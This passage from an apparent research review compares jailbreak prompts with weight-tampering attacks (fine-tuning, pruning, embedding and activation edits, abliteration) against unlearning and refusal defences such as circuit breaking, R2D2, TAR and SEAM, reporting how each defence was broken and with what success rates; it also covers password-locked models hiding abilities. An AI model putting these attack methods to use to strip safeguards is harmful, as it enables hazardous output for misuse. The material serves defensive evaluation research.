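The results of the pruning attack correlate perfectly with those of the best prompt attack. An evaluator who ran only the pruning attack would correctly pick A as the safest model to put behind a chat interface, but would underestimate the danger from prompts by a factor of four. Fine-tuning gives a conservative bound on that danger, because it never adds less than the best prompt does. But it wrongly makes B look safest, and it makes all three models look defenceless even though prompts gain very little from any of them.

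The real results follow this pattern fairly closely. For each of the 65 unlearned models, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks (one LoRA, one full) with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. Embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text were better predictors of the prompt results, in that models that gained more from these attacks also tended to gain more from the best prompt.

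The prompt attacks' success rates were even more closely correlated with each other, at between 0.78 and 0.97 across the 65 models. Correlations involving tampering were generally weaker and varied much more. For an evaluator who wants to predict how a model will fare against a further prompt attack, a different prompt attack is therefore the obvious test.

The paper's most general claim is that all eleven attacks exploit related weaknesses. The researchers measured how much each attack raised each model's WMDP-Bio accuracy. Describing a model's vulnerability would take about eleven numbers if each attack exploited a separate weakness, but only one if they all exploited the same weakness. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of the eleven scores that capture most of the variation between models, and three combinations captured 89% of it.

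That is weaker evidence for a weakness common to prompts and tampering than it appears. Five of the eleven columns are prompt attacks that nearly duplicate one another, so the grid was bound to compress well. Also, the most important of the three components separates the two fine-tuning attacks on biology from the other nine attacks. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved much like the prompt attacks that use no gradients, which is better evidence for a common weakness. Perhaps all these attacks disturb the defence without targeting it precisely, but the study didn't examine the mechanism.

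Che and colleagues also ran a more practical test, of whether tampering results help predict how well the strongest prompt attack on a model will work. They used linear regression to make this prediction from the results of a few other attacks, holding out all the models from one unlearning method at a time so that each forecast was for an unfamiliar defence. The best combination of four prompt attacks reached *r* = 0.77, and the best combination of four that could include tampering attacks reached 0.83. The main text labels these figures *r*, but the matching chart in the appendix shows *R*², the share of variation that a forecast explains. That share rises from 59% to 69% if the figures are correlations, or from 77% to 83% if they are already *R*². The improvement is modest either way, and it disappears when predicting the average prompt attack instead of the strongest.

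The researchers reasonably think this test understates the value of tampering attacks. The results of the two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so either could usually substitute for the other. But a new real-world attack may not resemble any attack the evaluator already has.

### Attacks that the predictions had not seen

The UK AI Security Institute supplied an attack of this kind, a private prompt attack that its own researchers on the project understood but their co-authors did not. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, down from 64. Most of the correlations weakened, but those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning remained. The bound therefore usually holds, but evaluators can't treat it as a guarantee.

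The Institute also tested the models on a separate set of questions about hazardous biology. Scores on these questions correlated with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. After the researchers accounted for this correlation, the success of tampering on WMDP-Bio did little to predict a model's scores on the new questions. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again partial exceptions. Tampering results therefore seem more useful for predicting the effect of new attacks on the same knowledge than for detecting other knowledge that may be suppressed in the model.

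Results for the nine chat models were similar, but rested on much less evidence. The models included the original Llama, several versions with extra safety training (such as circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR), and one "uncensored" version trained to comply with everything. The fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples and, this time, at most 16 steps. They did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one, where the best prompt attack did better. The best prompt also beat the best tampering attack on the original Llama in biology, by 75% to 71%. Fine-tuning is probably the stronger attack only where a defence is suppressing some knowledge or behaviour. Otherwise, a clever prompt can do as well or better.

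These nine models' results under tampering did not clearly correlate with their results under the five prompt attacks, though nine is probably too few to establish a correlation. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but that figure means little with so few models.

The researchers also tried Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs and the only prompt attack in the study that works over several turns of conversation. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success but did not generally exceed it, so it was not a reliable upper bound on Cascade's success.

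### How much weight the results can bear

"The best prompt attack" only means the best one the researchers tried. The other prompt attacks all used a single message, but Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, had versions of the same Llama model unlearn hazardous biology and then asked them to reconsider their answers, without saying whether the first answer was right. One version, trained with a method much like Gradient Difference, went from 26% to 48%. That 22-point gain is larger than any in the prompt column above, and it required no optimisation. An RMU model stayed at 27%. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used a broader set of prompts and brought a Llama-3-8B model defended with ELM to 49%, compared with 38% in Che and colleagues' study, though the comparison is rough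 because the training runs were different. The gap between prompts and tampering is therefore probably narrower than the table suggests, at least for some methods.

The 65 models also amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. Eight copies from one training run have much in common, and an early copy that has barely begun to unlearn has little for any attack to recover. That alone could make gains from prompts and gains from tampering rise together. The researchers reduced this problem by weighting each model by its unlearning score, which gives those early copies less influence. They also say that the data points are not independent and that readers shouldn't treat the *p*-values as formal tests. It is safer to treat the study as a comparison of eight methods on one base model.

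The study provides little evidence that the bound holds for useful models that resist fine-tuning, which a safety case would depend on. In a talk about the study, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case for closed models. If fine-tuning is almost always the stronger attack, a model that resists it should resist prompts too. But fine-tuning broke every unlearned model in the table that was still useful, and the bound held because the fine-tuning results were so high. TAR was the only method that tested whether the bound holds when those results are low, and the TAR models could barely write.

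The bound could also fail if the fine-tuning is poor. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough. Fine-tuning might be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them. This isn't a problem for WMDP-Bio, because the evaluator already has papers on the subject.

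The success of activation edits depends just as much on how well the attacker does them, so a tampering attack that fails may work when done better. In an earlier benchmark, steering a model's activations failed to bring out hidden abilities. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a better-targeted edit matched fine-tuning's results on multiple-choice questions.

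### Do other models behave the same way?

Tampering also works on many models besides Llama-3-8B. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and found at least one highly effective attack on each, even when attacks could reduce a model's abilities by no more than 10%. Harmful fine-tuning was also effective on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. As in Che and colleagues' study, fine-tuning was usually stronger than the embedding attack. But Hossain and colleagues ran no prompt attacks, so their results can't show whether the success of tampering attacks predicts the success of prompt attacks.

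The ranking of the defences in the table above may not carry over to other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten unlearning methods on models that handle images as well as text, in a framework that includes attacks on both the model and its inputs. Gradient Difference, which badly damaged Llama's writing, tied for the best overall score in that comparison, although the tasks and measures were also different.

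In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) put jailbreak prompts into harmful training examples, fine-tuned commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on them, and then used the same jailbreaks on the fine-tuned models. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts alone also tended to produce more harmful models after fine-tuning. This study compared different jailbreaks on the same model, whereas Che and colleagues compared different models. The result suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit a shared weakness, but it doesn't show that a model that resists one well will resist the other. The researchers caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts.

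Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, a study of 33 open models from six families. They attacked each model with six prompt methods, making 727 attempts for every harmful request, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. They then checked how well the outcome was predicted by three tests that take little compute: an embedding attack, prefilling, and asking the harmful question in plain words.

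The embedding attack predicted which models would resist prompt attacks, so that part of Che and colleagues' finding extends to other model families. But the plain question ranked the models even better. Across families, its rank correlation with the full set of attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. It almost never succeeded against the stronger models, but its rare successes were enough to rank them if the researchers asked at least 50 questions. An evaluator who only wants to know which of several models will best resist familiar jailbreaks may therefore have little reason to use the weights. Beyer and colleagues didn't try pruning or fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning gives a conservative bound on the success of prompt attacks in other model families.

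## Do defences built to stop jailbreak prompts survive access to the weights?

The best-studied defences of this kind date from 2024. Circuit breaking at first seemed to hold up about as well against attacks on the model's internals as against prompts. Later that year a better-run embedding attack broke it completely, and in 2025 a text-only attack did the same. Another defence, R2D2, resisted the gradient-guided prompts it was built to stop but failed against prompts written by a second language model that had no access to the defended model's weights. The models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are long out of date, so their 2024 success rates are only of historical interest, but the way each defence failed is still instructive.

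### How circuit breaking works

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training stops a model from starting a harmful answer, but that nothing stops the model from finishing one once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Their method, representation rerouting (RR), changes the activations that produce harmful text, so that the answer breaks down wherever that text starts.

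The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, written by a model without safety training. The researchers discarded any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many harmful requests, they added examples of refusals to the retain set. They also removed the requests from harmful examples, leaving only the answers, so that the training would affect the activations that matter once the model has failed to refuse.

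The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Write $h(x)$ for the original model's activations on a text *x*, and $h'(x)$ for those of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training therefore pushes the new activations away from the old ones until they are at right angles, and gains nothing by pushing further. For a harmless text $x_r$, the retain loss is the distance between the two sets of activations:

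$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The balance between the two changes during training. At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama-3, α was 10 and *T* was 150. The rerouting loss therefore starts with a coefficient of 10 and the retain loss with a coefficient of 0. Halfway through, the coefficients are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Ignoring the retain loss at the start does little harm, because the two models are still identical and the loss is zero. The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

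Zou and colleagues call the result "attack-agnostic". Developers who use adversarial training have to anticipate the attacks, and there are endless ways to phrase a jailbreak. But whether the attacker uses a story, a gibberish suffix or a prefill, the model has to produce the activations that generate harmful text. If the defence disrupts those activations, the developer only needs to cover the harmful outputs, not the inputs that lead to them.

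One of their checks supports this. They prefilled the opening of a set of harmful instructions and compared the two models' activations. From layer 10 onwards, the activations diverged sharply while the models were still reading the prefill.

The argument assumes that the training examples cover the activations an attack will use. When the researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model was most robust on its own category, and its protection on other categories depended largely on how similar they were. A defence could also fail within a category it was trained on if an attacker got the model to give the harmful answer in a way that produced unfamiliar activations. The argument also assumes that the attacker doesn't change the weights, because retraining the model can change how it produces harmful text.

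### The original results

The tests used HarmBench requests and attacks that were not included in training. The representation attack in the table is related to abliteration because it changes the model's activations at run time, adding a direction associated with harmful output.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | What the attacker needs | Refusal training only | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|
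| None (plain request) | Prompts | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | Prompts | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | Weights, to search for a prompt | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | Control of the answer's opening | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | Weights, to alter the input vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Representation attack | Weights, to alter activations | 91.2% | 8.7% |

On these figures, circuit breaking protects almost equally against white-box and black-box attacks. It cut the success rate of the embedding and representation attacks by about 90%, but that of PAIR, an ordinary prompt attack, by only 60%. The side effects were small. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its refusals of harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

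Circuit breaking also helped a model that reads images. The attacker used gradients to alter an image slightly so that the model would comply with the harmful request accompanying it. The defence cut compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. Computing the image requires the weights, but anyone can then upload it, much as anyone can paste in a GCG suffix.

None of these attacks retrains the model, so the results don't cover the strongest form of tampering. The researchers also ran the attacks themselves, and their unusually low figures for the embedding attack attracted attention.

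### A better embedding attack

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack with the original code, models and judge. They expected such an attack to succeed every time if the size of its changes is unlimited, based on work on image classifiers, so a success rate below 10% suggested a problem with the attack.

Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the original attack, and the first two raised its success rate on the circuit-broken Llama from 9.6% to 51.7% without extra computation. First, because the attack was very sensitive to its step size, they switched to an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient. Second, they changed the starting point from the vectors for a row of x's to the vectors for a sentence telling the model to comply. With the original starting point, the model sometimes produced the compliant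 opening the attacker wanted and then printed more x's. The original evaluation counted these answers as successes for the defence, though the attack itself had spoiled them.

The third change was to collect 20 answers to each request over the course of the attack and count the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. This raised the success rate to 100% on both the Llama and Mistral versions. The original 9.6% is better compared with the 51.7%, because the 100% also reflects more attempts. But someone running their own copy of a model can make as many attempts as they like, so 100% is the relevant figure for an open release.

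The judge seems not to have inflated these results. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, although the same request had produced other answers that were harmful. They also found three unsafe answers among 20 that the judge had labelled safe.

The gap between the 51.7% and the table's 80.4% for the undefended Llama doesn't show that circuit breaking still removed about a third of the risk, because the 80.4% comes from the older, weaker attack. The full new attack reached 100% on three other models without circuit breakers, so these results give no sign that the defence helps at all against a persistent attacker.

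### Is an unlimited embedding attack a fair test?

The two teams disagree less about the embedding attack than their results might suggest. Zou and colleagues call it "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs", since chat services accept words and not arbitrary vectors. They included it to approximate the worst an attacker might do. Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for proprietary models and mostly relevant to open ones. For other models they recommend it as a sanity check: if a defence appears to resist an attack with no limits, the evaluator should first suspect that the attack is flawed.

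Two earlier papers co-written by Schwinn argue that embedding attacks are a real threat to open models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes these attacks as considerably more powerful than attacks that must choose actual words, and raises the question of whether open models can be protected against them. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) reports that embedding attacks removed the safety training of four open models orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks.

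The test is fair for a downloadable model, because the attacker can submit vectors directly to it. The attack's 100% success rate is a poor guide to how well circuit breaking works behind a chat interface, where nobody can submit a vector. It is also useless for ranking defences, since every model fails. To compare them, an evaluator would have to limit the attack, for example by the number of optimisation steps, and see which model lasted longest.

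However, besides breaking the defence under a disputed threat model, the re-evaluation showed that the original embedding result depended on a badly tuned attack. That result had been the strongest sign that disrupting harmful activations works regardless of the attack.

### A model that resists gradients but not rewording

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which the HarmBench team introduced, fails in the opposite direction. It applies adversarial training to GCG. The developers keep a pool of 180 harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. In each round they draw eight, improve them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then update the model. One part of the loss makes the compliant opening that GCG is seeking less likely:

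$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p(\text{target} \mid x)\big)$$

One part of the training makes a fixed refusal more likely, and another preserves ordinary conversation. The suffixes keep adapting as the model learns. Training took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, while circuit breaking took 20 minutes on one.

Zou and colleagues tested R2D2 alongside a circuit-broken version of Mistral-7B:

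| Attack on Mistral-7B (2024) | No added defence | R2D2 | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breaking against GCG, which needs the weights, and far worse against PAIR and TAP-T, which don't. In TAP, a second model writes many variations of a prompt and discards the weak ones. TAP-T reuses prompts that TAP found against a different model, so the attacker doesn't need to query R2D2 to prepare them.

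R2D2's developers trained it from the base version of Mistral instead of the chat version, so the undefended column isn't an exact baseline for it. *HarmBench* provides a closer comparison with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base with much the same code. Across all types of harmful request, R2D2's training cut GCG's success rate from 69.5% to 5.5%, but PAIR's only from 58.8% to 48.0% and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%.

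This pattern has a simpler explanation than gradient masking, though it does resemble masking and GCG did struggle to make progress on R2D2's loss. GCG only appends a string to the request, whereas PAIR and TAP rewrite the whole request in ordinary language, and R2D2 had never trained on prompts like that. Its developers therefore suggest that adversarial training may need several kinds of attack. The prefilling result points to a further weakness, which is that R2D2 learned not to begin a compliant answer but often continued one that someone else had begun.

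Someone with the weights can also send a TAP-T prompt, so R2D2's white-box attack success rate is at least 68.7%, even though GCG alone gives only 7.8%.

Later tests confirm the general weakness, though some attacks succeeded far less often than in the earlier tests. *MixAT* (2025) retested R2D2 and found that GCG never succeeded and PAIR succeeded only 7.5% of the time. But PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded 65.0% of the time, and at least one attack worked on 77.5% of requests. R2D2 also scored only 30% on a test of answering harmless requests, compared with 100% for the undefended model, which may help explain why some attacks did so badly.

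The same paper trained a model against PAP alone, and the result was nearly the mirror image of R2D2:

| Zephyr-7B model | PAP | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| R2D2 (trained on GCG) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Trained on PAP | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG added | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on either kind of prompt left the model open to the other. MixAT perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests, some in plain wording and others first rewritten in the style of PAP, so part of its training combines two sorts of attack. This gave much broader protection but made the model more cautious. Its score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 98.8% to 74.0%, and adding GCG lowered it to 56.4%. All the attacks in this comparison work through the prompt, so it shows how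 protection can spread from one kind of text to another but does not test whether that protection survives tampering with the weights.

### Text prompts that defeat circuit breaking

Circuit breaking had stopped nearly all GCG attacks in 2024, but GCG has a weakness of its own. It looks for a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely, and a circuit-broken model can begin with that opening and then break down. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave GCG a different goal:

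$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

Here *y* is the model's answer to prompt *x*, and *R* is the judge's score for how harmful that answer is. At each step the attack generates a few answers, scores them, and changes the prompt to make the more harmful ones more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. It can therefore target any harmful answer the model is likely to give, instead of an answer with one fixed opening.

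On the undefended Llama-3-8B, the new goal raised GCG's success from 35% to 73%. On the circuit-broken version, it raised success from 2% to 23%, and to 50% on requests where the researchers had already broken the undefended model and could start from its harmful answers. Both models were therefore less robust to GCG than the standard attack had suggested. Circuit breaking still gave considerable protection, since it cut the stronger attack's success from 73% to 23%, and the circuit-broken model's answers often degenerated into stuttering towards the end.

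Nasr and colleagues had more success without gradients, using an attacking language model that they trained by reinforcement learning. For each request, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five rounds. In each round it proposed a prompt and received the target's answer and a score. It also received the original paper's description of the defence. Against circuit breaking, it succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

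This attack doesn't need the weights, but it does need more than an ordinary chat window. Its score combined the judge's verdict with the probability that the target assigned to a harmful answer, so the attacker had to see token probabilities. The attacker also had up to 160 attempts per request and ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether the defence could be broken at all. Their 100% success rate therefore doesn't show that a casual user could jailbreak the model, but it does show that the low figures from 2024 understated what a determined attacker could do with prompts.

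They attribute the failure to training on a fixed set of attacks, which makes a defence strong against those attacks but weak against new ones. This explanation fits circuit breaking only loosely, because circuit breaking trains on harmful answers rather than attack prompts, though Zou and colleagues did use a fixed set of attack prompts to choose its settings. More likely, the training examples didn't cover all the ways the model can produce a harmful answer. An attacker who searches over answers, or learns from failed attempts, can find ways the training missed.

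An attacker can also directly change the probabilities that a model assigns to its next tokens, as *JULI* (2025) does. In tests on a circuit-broken Llama-3-8B, the defence stopped most of the older attacks, and GCG scored only 1.93 for harmfulness. JULI scored 3.08, and one of the older methods reached 4.28. So the protection was weaker against some attacks on the model's output instead of its input.

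### Longer conversations

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. In a longer conversation, an attacker can start with harmless questions and gradually approach the harmful one. *X-Boundary* (2025) tested a related defence, which also acts on the model's representations, against three automated attacks of this kind on Mistral-7B. When trained only on single-turn examples, the defence cut the attacks' success rates from 70%, 49.5% and 40% to 46%, 28% and 20%. Adding multi-turn examples brought all three down to 15% or less, but the model then refused 55% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 18%.

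X-Boundary's full method adds harmless examples that lie close to the harmful ones, and a loss that keeps the two apart. These additions kept the success rate of multi-turn attacks at 16% or less and reduced refusals in the same test to 10.3%. Even defences that act on activations can therefore depend on the form of the conversations in their training data.

People may do better than these automated attacks. Schwinn and Geisler mention that outside testers were finding handwritten jailbreaks for circuit-broken models in 2024. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which over 500 people together beat every defence included, but circuit breaking was not one of them.

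### Fine-tuning

Circuit breaking is a brief fine-tuning, so someone with the weights might expect to undo it with another brief fine-tuning. Consistent with this, when Che and colleagues tested the biology version, tampering restored most of the knowledge that prompts could not restore.

The evidence is more favourable for harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned the later Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data. With ordinary fine-tuning, as few as ten examples broke the model, and attacks then succeeded on 70.5% to 75.0% of requests across three benchmarks. The range was 21.5% to 27.0% with circuit breaking and 10.5% to 14.5% with RepBend, a related method. The paper's own method kept the rate below 2%.

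These reductions are large, but *RefusalGuard* attributes them to constraining how fine-tuning can change the model's representations. A company could enforce this constraint, or the modified fine-tuning objective that Qi and colleagues proposed, in its own fine-tuning service but not after openly releasing the weights.

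## Do defences built to resist fine-tuning also stop prompts and activation edits?

Defences built to resist fine-tuning do not reliably stop prompts or activation edits. TAR and SEAM, two methods that make a model harder to retrain for harm, do have some effect against prompts. SEAM made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests in plain wording. But the same SEAM model went from complying with 2% of requests to 73% when researchers removed its refusal direction, an edit that takes little compute and no training. Two newer defences are designed to resist that edit. One left fine-tuning as effective as before, and the other's developers do not claim that it protects against fine-tuning.

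### How TAR rehearses the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, make fine-tuning attacks part of the defender's own training. They start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and then repeat a cycle:

1. Copy the weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for up to 64 steps. Call the result attack(θ).
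2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would produce a safer copy.

The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of rehearsed attacks, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ measures how unsafe the attacked copy is, and the two λs weight the two losses. The retain loss, which preserves usefulness, is the sum of the model's prediction error on harmless text and the squared distance between its current activations and its activations before the rehearsals began.

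The third step uses an approximation, because tracing exactly how a change to the original weights affects the copy through every step of the simulated attack would take too much computation. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, computes the gradient at the attacked copy, and applies it to the original.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ strongly affects how much of the attack the model learns to obstruct. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the copy for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, which eventually obstructed the whole attack. When they instead made the copy as bad as possible at predicting hazardous text, the model learned to obstruct only the start of the attack, and the simulated attacker quickly recovered. For refusals, they rewarded the copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

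TAR was much better at suppressing hazardous knowledge than at preserving refusals. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 35.2% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. However, TAR also lowered the score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. In the refusal tests, five fine-tuning attacks succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time against TAR, 72.5% against the ordinary model and 84.8% against the circuit-broken model. This last result conflicts with the more favourable fine-tuning results for circuit breaking in *RefusalGuard*, though the two studies used different attacks and different versions of Llama.

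Even among fine-tuning attacks, TAR's protection depends on which attacks the developer simulates when training the defence. One attack fine-tuned the model first on harmless text and then on biology. It restored WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7%, but reached only 29.7% after Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to the simulated attacks.

Neither TAR nor RepNoise was trained against jailbreak prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, say they "focus solely on fine-tuning adversaries" and suggest defending against prompts too in future work. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that RepNoise's developers also considered only attackers who fine-tune. The same paper found that small changes to the fine-tuning or to the prompt template could make both defences look much weaker. The first TAR models had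 what their developers later called an "unintended input-space vulnerability". They traced it to hazardous material that had slipped into the supposedly harmless training data, and it disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained.

### How SEAM makes harmful training backfire

TAR tries to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, let it proceed but make it ruin the model. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful data moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the error on harmless tasks then changes by about

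$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\, g_b^{\top} g_a = -\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

If the two gradients point the same way, the attacker's training improves harmless tasks too. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is negative and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise that cosine. Its full loss is

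$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the model's error on harmful answers, so the attacker starts further from the goal, needs more steps and does more damage on the way. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues found that it also preserved usefulness better than training on harmless conversations. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so they estimate its gradient by shifting the weights slightly and comparing the gradients before and after.

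In one of their experiments, SEAM was trained on seven categories of harm and attacked with data from seven others. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's answers, and ability is the average score on four general tests.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
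| Learning rate 0.00002 | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Learning rate 0.00008 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Learning rate 0.0002 | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Stronger attacks destroyed the model, as intended, and the weakest attack was arguably the most successful. In a related test, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. By that standard, the weakest attack narrowly succeeded.

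They describe their attacker as having white-box access, meaning that the attacker can choose the learning rate, the optimiser and other settings, but this attacker only fine-tunes the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences of this kind erode if the fine-tuning continues. Other attacks involve no fine-tuning.

### Prefilling and abliteration

TAR applies its safety loss to the weights that its simulated fine-tuning reaches, and SEAM's trap works against attackers who follow the gradient of harmful training. Prefilling doesn't change the weights, and abliteration may change them in ways that harmful training never would.

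Kuo and colleagues tested whether this gap matters in practice. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used HarmBench's judge to score the answers to requests from three benchmarks. Their TAR training simulated only 4 to 16 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 64 in the original, to balance harmful compliance against unnecessary refusals. For prefilling, they started every answer with the same generic phrase. For abliteration, they edited each of the model's 32 layers separately at three strengths, producing 96 edited models, and counted an attack as successful if any of the 96 complied with the request.

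| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
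| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gave some protection against prompts. Attacks succeeded less often against it than against the undefended model in every comparison without abliteration, which makes sense because SEAM trains directly on refusals. TAR's results were mixed, and on HarmBench it complied with plain requests four times as often as the undefended model.

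The low prefilling figures are little evidence of how well the defences resist stronger prompts. The same attack reached only 11% on HarmBench even against the undefended model, whereas prefilling succeeded 84.9% of the time against the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the original circuit-breaking study. Prefilling with a single generic opening is evidently a weak version of the attack. Kuo and colleagues also didn't try persistent jailbreaks such as PAIR.

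Abliteration almost entirely defeated SEAM on two of the three benchmarks without triggering the self-destruction. A single edit applied to all inputs lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the model still worked.

TAR looks more robust, but it is also a much weaker model, scoring 47.4% on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended Llama. Abliteration barely changed TAR's MMLU score but reduced the quality of its answers to ordinary instructions, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 28.9 to 21.6. TAR may therefore seem resistant partly because it can't write a good harmful answer. Kuo and colleagues offer a different explanation. After abliteration, TAR's activations separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly than SEAM's did, and SEAM's more clearly than the undefended model's, which matches the order of their resistance.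 But in an undefended 1B model, the activations for some harmful requests moved towards the harmless group and the model still refused them, so separation can't fully explain resistance.

### Other models

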